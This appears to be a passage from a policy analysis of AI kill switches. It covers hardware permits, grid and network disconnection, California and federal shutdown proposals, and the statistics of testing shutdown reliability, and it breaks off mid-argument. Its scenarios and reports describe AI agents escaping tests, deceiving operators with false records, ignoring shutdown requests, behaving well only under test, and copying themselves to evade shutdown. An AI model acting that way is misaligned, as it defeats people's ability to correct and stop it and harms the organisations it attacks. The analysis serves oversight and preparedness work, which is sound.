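*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of which controls are feasible, describes enforcement built into hardware as "largely theoretical". *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) proposes a permit that states a computing budget as well as an expiry date, with a separate limit in the hardware that no permit could exceed. A stolen signing key would then be less useful, because the thief couldn't raise the hardware limit.

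Funders have paid for work on prototypes. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round meant to show that flexHEGs are feasible, funded by the investor Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. The fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) put the likely total at $1 million to $4 million. Longterm Wiki, which collects grant records, lists $500,000 from Tallinn to the company Saturn Data for flexHEG prototypes. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offers a further $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of chip controls, including location checks. These sums are small for chip development, and nobody appears to have published a test of an AI chip that stops when its permit lapses.

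In September 2026, NVIDIA announced a different kind of control, a safety platform in which a program called Sentry watches AI agents from a separate processor, outside the environment where they run. NVIDIA (2026) argues that agents need independent controls because some had escaped from test environments. Lacsina (2026), in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, reports that Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds. This is far faster than waiting for a permit to expire, but Sentry acts on individual agents, while a permit determines whether the chip works.

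The company has also moved towards tracking chips. In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to a Senate committee on 3 December, its chief executive said it had deployed Fleet Intelligence to detect smuggling. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's account that NVIDIA representatives told him they could implement the location checks in the proposed Chip Security Act. NVIDIA's industry association had called those checks "potentially infeasible". Finding a chip is a much smaller step than disabling it, but the episode suggests that public statements about what chips can't do deserve some scepticism.

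A permit system would not cover most chips already sold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes that current hardware has no permit mechanism and that nobody can add one unless the chip already has suitable firmware. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip required a permit from a certain date, older chips would still provide half the total after ten months and an eighth after thirty. The older chips would keep working until their owners retired them, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights could run the model on those chips without a permit.

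## Cutting off a data centre's network or power

Even chips that don't require a permit need electricity, and a model running on them can affect the outside world only through a network. A data centre gets both through cables that other companies usually own, so cutting those cables might stop a system even if its developer can't or won't stop it.

Feldgoise and colleagues describe several levels at which people could stop an AI system, from chips and buildings to the software and communications that let it act online. They call the person or company with technical control of the switch at each level the intervention owner. This may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. An electricity company, for example, can cut power to a building without being involved with the model inside it.

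Interventions at each level can be narrow or broad. A network provider can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre can cut power to one chip or to the whole site. If someone is misusing a commercial model over the internet, blocking their address or their access to the model may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader interventions by different owners. The broader the intervention, the more it disrupts people who have nothing to do with the incident.

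Before ordering a stop, officials would therefore need to know where the incident is coming from, how to end it with the least disruption, and who can do that. They would also need a way to check that the intervention had worked.

### Six steps, ending with the grid

A white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab examines the bluntest intervention. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that if the United States had to stop an AI system tomorrow by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. They place disconnection from the grid at the end of a ladder of responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

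| Step | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
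| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network companies and the data centre operator | Someone misses a connection, or the legal powers prove unsuitable |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

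The last step matters only if the earlier ones fail. Colgan and colleagues give four ways they could. The developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to, the system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving or pressuring the people involved, so treating them as independent and multiplying their probabilities would underestimate the risk.

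In their illustrative scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data centre, where many customers keep their servers. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments from them. The firm notices nothing because the agent gives it false records.

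Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderate danger. In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, but they would be less likely to do so for even a serious extortion scheme. Officials who ignored the law would still have to find the right building and deal with its generators.

### Finding the building and getting an order

The white paper identifies five ways a power shutdown could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

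*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* argues that large data centres should be easy to locate. Software moves easily and smugglers can move chips, but a site that uses hundreds of megawatts needs land, cooling, substations and official approval. Power controls may also fail for different reasons from controls on software or chips, which would make them a useful addition. The argument about location works well for the sites that train the largest models. But Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places where a rogue agent could run are smaller, more numerous and harder to find.

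Planned grid rules might help with the largest sites. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes draft rules from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. Owners and operators would have to register computing sites that use at least 50 megawatts (MW) and have a high-voltage connection. Officials would then know whom to call about a large data centre, but the register would not cover smaller ones or show which customer's servers were running the agent.

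The legal problem is more serious, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). Grid laws don't anticipate an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, let alone one whose computers are harming people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, which takes time. They regard grid disconnection as a weak backstop at best.

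American authorities have some emergency powers over large electricity users. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports an October 2026 order that allowed large users to be directed onto backup power if necessary. The purpose is to free electricity for everyone else, and the data centres keep running, so this would not help anyone trying to stop an AI system.

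### What happened when data centres left the grid

Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, lists three large transfers to backup power since 2024, all in the area served by the utility Dominion.

On 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a high-voltage line. The line's automatic controls tried repeatedly to reconnect it, causing six drops in voltage within 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Data centres using about 1,500 MW switched to backup power. NERC's *Incident Review* explains that when the voltage drops, batteries take over at once and supply the computers until the grid recovers or a generator starts. Some data centres also count the drops, and after a set number, typically three within a minute,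 they stay on backup power until somebody reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the third drop and did not return for hours.

In February 2025, another line fault led roughly 40 data centres to switch at the same time. They had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes, according to *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026).

The largest event came on 22 July 2026, when part of a power line pulled loose. Data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage on the grid, which caused a second group, using 1,099 MW, to switch too. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

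In all three events, the data centres' own equipment switched them to backup power, and in 2024 NERC found that the utility had disconnected none of them. The events therefore did not test a deliberate cut-off. But the batteries and generators respond to any loss of voltage, so they would presumably respond to a deliberate one too. To stop the computers quickly, somebody would also have to turn off the generators. The data centre's operator is best placed to do that, but the operator's refusal or absence may be the reason for cutting the power.

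The events also give some idea of how a sudden disconnection affects the grid. When a large user disconnects, supply exceeds demand, and the resulting rise in frequency and voltage can damage equipment. In July 2026, PJM lost nearly 4 per cent of its total load within about a minute. Its operators corrected the imbalance in nine minutes, without significant effects on reliability. The grid could probably cope with losing one data centre, which would be a much smaller change. Disconnecting a whole region's data centres would be riskier. The cluster in Loudoun County, Virginia, can use about 4,250 MW. NERC warns that reconnecting large users without careful control can also cause problems.

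### Acting before the system moves

Even a complete loss of power helps only if the agent is running on hardware that people can identify and can't quickly start running again elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to such agents and note that some others seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. Cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up on other computers before people detect it and order a shutdown.

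An invented example shows how the timing works. Suppose an agent starts trying to move, and the people responding need the following number of hours for each stage:

| Stage | Operator cooperates | Court order and grid cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | 24 | 24 |
| Find the building | 12 | 12 |
| Decide, and obtain any order | 2 | 72 |
| Disconnect the building | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for backup power to run out | 0 | 48 |
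| **Total** | **39** | **157** |

If the agent needs 120 hours to re-establish itself, a cooperative operator stops it with 81 hours to spare, but the court order comes 37 hours too late. If the agent needs only 20 hours, it escapes in both cases. Cutting detection time from 24 hours to 4 would let the cooperative operator stop even this agent, after 19 hours, but the court order would still take 137 hours.

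Cutting the network at the same time as the power would stop the slower agent from copying itself elsewhere, although it would still be running on backup power after 109 hours. This works only if every connection is closed, because one missed connection gives the agent up to 48 more hours to use it. Steps 5 and 6 of the ladder are therefore more useful when taken at the same time than one after the other.

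Detection could easily take longer than in the example. OpenAI took four days to trace the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face to its own agents. If detecting the agent and finding the building took those 96 hours instead of 36, the total would be 99 hours with a cooperative operator and 169 hours with a court order, even with the network cut. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the agent has been active for weeks before anyone notices. Any copy it made during that time would survive the power cut.

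### Damage to hospitals, utilities and other users

Cutting power to a colocation data centre stops the computing of every customer in the building. In a hypothetical 60 MW building where the agent used 2 MW, the shutdown would also stop 58 MW of other customers' computing.

Some of those people may provide essential services. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American critical infrastructure is coming to depend on AI faster than people are learning to manage the risks. A hospital's generators can keep its wards running, but they can't restore records or software hosted in a data centre elsewhere. A utility might lose the tools it uses to manage a power failure. Dominion says the two main data centre clusters in northern Virginia handle 70 per cent of the world's internet traffic. Even if the true share is much lower, a regional shutdown could affect people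 far from Virginia.

The organisations in Colgan and colleagues' scenario could be harmed first by the agent's intrusion and then by losing services they need to recover from it. Cutting the agent's power would not close the accounts it had created on their systems, so they would still have to search those systems for anything it left behind.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic losses of control into those where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. If it is impossible, the only useful preparation is to limit what an AI system could attack. A power cut belongs in the first group, where officials have to decide whether regaining control is worth the damage.

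That decision depends partly on how reliable the cut-off is. Suppose a shutdown would do 10 units of damage and a rogue agent would do 100. If the shutdown is certain to work, it is worth ordering once the chance that the agent is out of control exceeds 10 per cent. If the shutdown works only half the time, that chance has to exceed 20 per cent. Officials with an unreliable switch would therefore need stronger evidence before using it, and gathering that evidence would give the agent more time to move.

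Companies have reason to hesitate because a shutdown interrupts their business and may help their competitors. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch," even where one would be easy to build. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, added that people might have to decide whether to use one before they had all the information.

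### Preparing for a loss of control

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND examined how ready governments and developers were for an AI system that escaped human oversight. They found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They also warned that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

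Many of their recommendations would save time at a particular stage of the response:

- **Detection:** Governments and developers should agree on what counts as a loss of control and how to recognise it. Governments should also consider requiring developers to report incidents, and should protect employees who raise concerns.
- **Location:** Governments should improve the sharing of information, including by tracking computing resources.
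- **Decision:** Developers should establish clear procedures for escalating an incident and practise them regularly.
- **Containment:** Developers should prepare measures that are fast and flexible.

They also recommend stronger protection for model weights, which would make it harder for an agent to re-establish itself elsewhere and so give people more time to respond.

Other work adds detail to this plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes monitoring for a loss of control with the methods intelligence agencies use to give early warning of other threats. In RAND crisis exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan before any crisis began. China has begun such planning. *Emergency Response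 Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that a Chinese standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

For a power cut, the most valuable preparation may be an agreement with the data centre's operator. In the timing example, an operator who had agreed in advance to shut off the generators as well as the grid supply would save 118 hours compared with a court order, far more than even instant detection would. Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

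## What governments would require a kill switch to prove

Most government proposals for a kill switch specify who may order a stop. California's plan would also require developers to show that they can carry out such an order, while the leading federal bill provides for a check only after someone orders a stop. Neither proposal is law yet.

### California's order and recommendations

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex, a legislation tracker. An outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just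 as dangerous.

Newsom returned to the idea after the incidents of summer 2026. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, he gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of several changes to the law. One was a kill switch for frontier models, which an independent verification organisation (IVO) would continually check to confirm that it works. An IVO is an outside body that the state certifies to examine AI systems for safety risks. Newsom also asked about placing IVOs inside developers' laboratories.

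Ongoing checks would be a significant change from the yearly audit in SB 1047. If a developer releases a new model every two months, a yearly audit covers one model in six. Results for one model don't carry over to the next, as the gap between Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in *ShutdownMod* shows.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the agency's recommendations, which came out on 18 November. Companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), state officials would use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large systems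 would also have to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency.

If governments require a demonstration, each developer has to prove that a kill switch is feasible for its own models. This seems sensible, because feasibility depends on where the copies are. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can demonstrate a shutdown by performing one. But a developer can't demonstrate control over copies on other people's computers once it has published the weights, so a strict version of the rule could effectively ban publishing the weights of large models.

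A government's power to order a shutdown may matter less than a demonstration that the kill switch works. The power to order a shutdown helps when a company could stop its system but won't, but not when the company hasn't noticed the problem or when it obeys the order and the switch fails.

### Who would check the switch

No officially certified IVO exists yet to carry out the verification. Newsom's order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for certifying IVOs, and until 1 December 2027 to complete preparatory work under a separate law that creates a register of AI auditors. Verification under a law passed early in 2027 would therefore have to wait until IVOs were certified.

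The inspectors also have to be independent of the companies they inspect. Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. The recommendations would let the state revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise. They also suggest that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies choose their own. This would address the pressure more directly, because an auditor could report a faulty switch without risking its next contract.

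The recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which could determine whether a shutdown order comes in time. If a rogue agent needs five days to set itself up on other computers, a report after 48 hours leaves three days to act, while a report on the fifteenth day comes ten days too late.

Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) collects supporters' responses. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the detailed guidance on emergency shutdown powers. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI developers, urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or act under his existing powers.

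Members introduced several AI bills when the legislature returned on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026) supports two of them in *RTFB*. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, the state's existing frontier AI safety law, and he expects it to pass in a similar form. SB 27 is more aggressive and would limit how much computing power companies devote to using AI for AI research. It could also limit how fast AI capabilities advance. Slowing that advance would serve some of the same purpose as a kill switch by giving people more time to test their controls before they need them.

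### The federal bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. OpenAI had disclosed its models' intrusion at Hugging Face days earlier, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*.

Under the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company is covered if it meets three conditions:

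- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, or operates a product that incorporates such a system.
- It makes the system available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts companies that offer their systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary of Homeland Security would revise the definitions every year, taking into account the burden on small businesses and how developers release their weights.

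These thresholds exclude some of the cases where a switch would be hardest to use. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario would probably earn too little to be covered. The developer that licensed the model to the firm might well be covered, but couldn't stop the adapted agent.

Each covered company would have to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

1. Stop inference.
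2. End users' access to the system.
3. Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk.
4. Shut down the system.

The bill doesn't define shutting down or specify how it differs from stopping inference. It also doesn't expressly require a company to revoke credentials an agent has acquired, or to remove programs the agent has left on other people's servers. A company could therefore have all four capabilities and still leave part of an agent's activity running.

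When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated response. Companies might slow the system, restrict one of its abilities or suspend it before shutting it down. They might also move services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These options would make it easier to justify acting early, because officials wouldn't have to choose between doing nothing and cutting off every user. The Secretary would also have to consider whether these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

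### What would trigger an order

The Secretary, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
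- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

Examples of a loss of control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission. Most of these incidents count even if no one has been hurt, so officials could act on a warning sign.

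Read literally, however, some of the triggers would cover very minor events. Suppose a company's agents receive 10,000 genuine shutdown requests a day and ignore 0.3 per cent of them, the lowest rate in *ShutdownMod* after a successful signature check. The company would have 30 possible incidents of interference a day. The Secretary could order only a proportionate response, so an agent that ignored a request in order to finish a bug fix would not have to lead to a national shutdown. But the company would have to report each covered incident within 15 days, and the serious ones might be hard to find among the rest.

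It is less clear whether the bill covers an agent that escapes from a test. The bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (adversarial tests in a controlled environment) or "other structured testing". An escaped agent is no longer in a controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that its test was still under way.

### An audit after the order

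A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and the records of its activity. It must also notify users as far as practicable and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The Secretary must then verify this through an audit, an on-site inspection, the system's own data or some other forensic review.

This audit establishes whether a company complied with a particular order, so it takes place only after the switch has been needed in an emergency. The bill requires companies to maintain their shutdown capabilities, but it doesn't require a drill, demonstration or inspection beforehand, or set a maximum time for a shutdown. The Secretary could demand documents and open investigations, and might write a testing requirement into the rules, but the bill doesn't oblige the Secretary to do so. CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down.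 These would be due 180 days after the bill became law, while the compulsory rules would be due after 90.

The penalty rules could make a company less willing to look for faults, because the time allowed for fixing a defect starts only when the company discovers it. The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for violating the law in general and $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. But a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose a company receives an order on 1 March and discovers that day that its shutdown command reaches only nine of its ten data centres. If it repairs the fault by 31 March, it could argue that it never broke the law, even though the system kept running for 30 days.

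A fine of $20 million a day is a strong deterrent for the smallest company covered, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI system. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, the fine is about 15 per cent of daily revenue. Such a company might prefer to pay the fine for a few days rather than obey an order it thought was mistaken. The Secretary could ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, but the bill gives officials no power to operate the switch themselves. If the company still refused, officials would face the legal obstacles to cutting its power that Colgan and colleagues describe.

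The bill went to the House Committee on Homeland Security, where it remained in early September. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes a newer federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released in outline on 19 November. The outline includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". An updated version of another newer bill, the FRONTIER Act, would reportedly guarantee IVOs inside access to developers.

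### Who decides, and on what evidence

The federal government has already forced the withdrawal of two models without any of these laws. Anthropic withdrew them in June 2026 because of an order from the Commerce Department, which relied on export-control law. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's response in *Lawfare*, a publication on national security law. He argued that the government can exert great control over frontier AI in the name of national security, but that no consistent body of law determines when it should do so or what standard it has to meet.

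In September, President Trump suggested that the means to stop AI systems already exist, saying that we "always have something to stop them" (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). The June order supports this claim only for a company that obeys and controls every copy of its model.

Writing with Lisa Klaassen in *Lawfare*, Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers want kill switches without having made clear who would use them, what they would shut off or when this would be justified. The proposals give different answers:

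| Proposal or precedent | Who could order a stop | Grounds | Check on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | State officials | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | Demonstration of the ability to shut down, with independent verification |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Audit after an order |
| ARI's framework | The government | An imminent threat that existing standards don't address | Government testing and inspection from the outset |
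| June 2026 order | Commerce Department | No set standard | None |

The framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would subject the emergency power to prompt court review, which addresses part of the worry about abuse. The AI Kill Switch Act also allows appeals, but they give less protection while the system is off. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order remains in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't respond within five days, the petition fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Since a wrongful shutdown could last for weeks, even a company confident of winning might suffer serious losses.

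Bureau of AI criticises California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" as matters of judgement that nobody can measure. The AI Kill Switch Act answers this objection better because it lists incidents, although the list is broad. California better addresses whether the switch works. The switch's reliability also affects when officials can justify using it, because they need stronger evidence if it may not work.

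Some critics think a compulsory switch would be dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its servers to lock out its operators. A shutdown command that depended on those passwords would fail, which is a reason to test the switch without them. NVIDIA's warning that hackers could seize a kill switch also applies, though less directly than it does to chips. Under both California's plan and the federal bill, officials would send an order to a company, whose staff would carry it out, so an attacker would have to deceive those staff or break into the company's controls.

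### Systems built in another country

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The title refers to the argument that a national switch would still leave Britain at the mercy of superintelligences created in the United States, which would be outside its control.

That is right about a system running on American servers, but less convincing for one in a British data centre, where the government would otherwise depend on a foreign company to act. American decisions already affect British users, since Anthropic responded to the June order by withdrawing its models from everyone.

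The European Union relies on controlling access to its market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require providers to restrict general-purpose models or withdraw them from sale. This could keep a dangerous model away from European customers, but it would not stop copies from running elsewhere.

California is in a stronger position than Britain because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, according to Newsom's order. Officials there could pressure the companies themselves, wherever their servers are. Newsom has also urged Congress and President Trump to adopt the state's framework or treat it as a minimum.

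## How a kill switch would be tested before it was relied on

Chemical plants test their emergency shutdown systems regularly, and their engineers have a standard measure of how reliable such a system is. The measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system won't work when a hazard arises. The International Electrotechnical Commission, or IEC, publishes the governing standard, IEC 61508. It defines four safety integrity levels, which for systems that rarely have to act are:

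| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Failures in a million demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10 to 100 |

### How often engineers test

A shutdown system does nothing on an ordinary day, so it can break without anyone noticing. The British safety regulator HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of a hidden fault grows until a test reveals the fault and someone repairs it. If faults appear at a constant rate λ and a test every T hours finds all of them, a fault stays hidden for half that time on average. The average probability that the system fails when needed is then about λT/2.

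*Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017) gives the example of a system that develops 1.6 dangerous hidden faults per million hours, or about one every 71 years. If the system is tested every year (8,760 hours), its average probability of failure is 0.0000016 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.7 per cent, which is level 2. Testing every two years doubles the probability to 1.4 per cent, which drops the same equipment to level 1, and testing every ten years raises it to 7 per cent.

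When tests miss some faults, those faults accumulate and the system becomes less reliable each year. In another of Green and Bell's examples, a yearly test that finds every fault keeps the average chance of the system failing when needed at 0.04 per cent. If the test finds only half of the faults, the average reaches 0.24 per cent after ten years, a drop from safety integrity level 3 to level 2. HSE lists reasons why tests miss faults, for instance that a canister of explosion-suppression powder can't be tested without using it up.

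### A machine that can anticipate the test

The formula works for a valve because a valve behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is testing it, but an AI system that recognises a test may behave differently. If an agent stops every time testers ask it to but ignores one genuine request in five, the tests will measure a failure rate of zero when the true rate is 20 per cent. Testing every week instead of every year would not correct this error.

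The formula also needs a value for λ, which engineers get from long experience with identical equipment. Green and Bell work one out from 750 devices that had 14 dangerous failures in ten years. AI developers replace their models too quickly to build up such a record.

Industrial standards give little guidance on deliberate interference. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 covers malevolent action only in its requirements for analysing hazards and risks, and refers readers to separate security standards. The new edition's software requirements reached the formal approval stage in June 2026, according to IEC.

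In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) proves that no finite assessment can rule out an attacker who leaves a system alone until it is certified and then interferes. He compares this to cars with devices that made them comply during tests but not in use. Over H later uses, such an attacker can cause at least H(v − p)(1 − γ) extra failures on average, where v is the failure rate under attack, p is the rate without an attack, and 1 − γ is the lowest acceptable chance that a sound system is certified. With 1,000 uses, failure rates of 20 and 0.1 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance of certification, that is 1,000 × 0.199 × 0.95 = 189 extra failures. A harder test doesn't lower this figure if sound systems must still pass it equally often.

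Singh's attacker is outside the model, but a model that behaved well only until it was approved would present the same problem. His result assumes that nobody inspects the system after certification or can withdraw the certificate. In one of his experiments, continued monitoring with the power to revoke permission reduced security violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks, although the system also carried out fewer tasks.

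### What a clean set of tests proves

Even if a system can't anticipate its tests, passing all of them doesn't prove that it never fails. If it fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so a tester who has seen no failures can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. For example, sixty operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of 5 per cent.

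By the same rule, it takes about 300 tests without a failure to show that a kill switch meets level 2, 3,000 for level 3 and 30,000 for level 4. *ShutdownMod* gave each model about 3,000 shutdown requests in recorded developer sessions, and four of the seven had no failures. If the tests were independent, each of those four would have a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, which would still allow up to a thousand failures in a million requests.

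The tests were probably not independent, though, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) states the rule only for independent trials. The 3,000 requests came from 50 sessions of 60 requests each, and a model that stops once in a session will probably stop there again. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that if results within a group always match, the whole group counts as one observation. That would leave only 50 observations and a bound of 3/50, or 6 per cent.

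The effective number of tests is probably between the number of tasks and the total number of tests. Statisticians estimate it as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of tests, m is the number of tests per task, and ρ is the correlation between results within a task. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do office work, measured a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot. Its tasks and scoring differ from those in *ShutdownMod*, so the figure is only an illustration here.

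| Correlation within a session | Effective number of tests | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 435 | 0.7% |
| 0.48 | 102 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 50 | 6% |

Adding tasks narrows the bound much more efficiently than repeating requests. At a correlation of 0.48, doubling the number of requests in each session raises the effective number of tests only from 102 to 103, while spreading the original 3,000 requests over 100 sessions raises it to 201.

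The wording of the request creates a similar problem. *ShutdownMod* used only six wordings and treated them as fixed when calculating its confidence intervals, so the intervals don't include uncertainty about how a model would respond to a different wording.

Clean results are also better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that 520 clean tests reduce the odds that a failure rate is 1 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent by a factor of about 14. The same tests reduce the odds that it is 0.1 per cent rather than 0.05 per cent by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur's subject is harmful answers, but the arithmetic is the same for shutdown requests.

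An operator whose request to stop fails can ask again, but a model that carried on because its work was nearly finished would probably do so a second time. If one request failed one time in a thousand, two would both fail one time in a million only if the failures were unrelated. Ending the session from outside the model would help more than asking again, because it is less likely to fail for the same reason as the first request.

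### Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations

These bounds apply only to requests like the ones in the tests, and an emergency may be nothing like them. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, studied what an agent might do in situations its training never covered. They start from the fact that several goals can fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels that always had a coin at the end, so its behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and that of reaching the end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

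Krakovna and Kramar call a goal training-compatible if what the agent did in training was the best way to pursue it. They then suppose that the agent faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Their argument has four steps:

1. Take any training-compatible goal that makes shutting down the best choice in the new situation.
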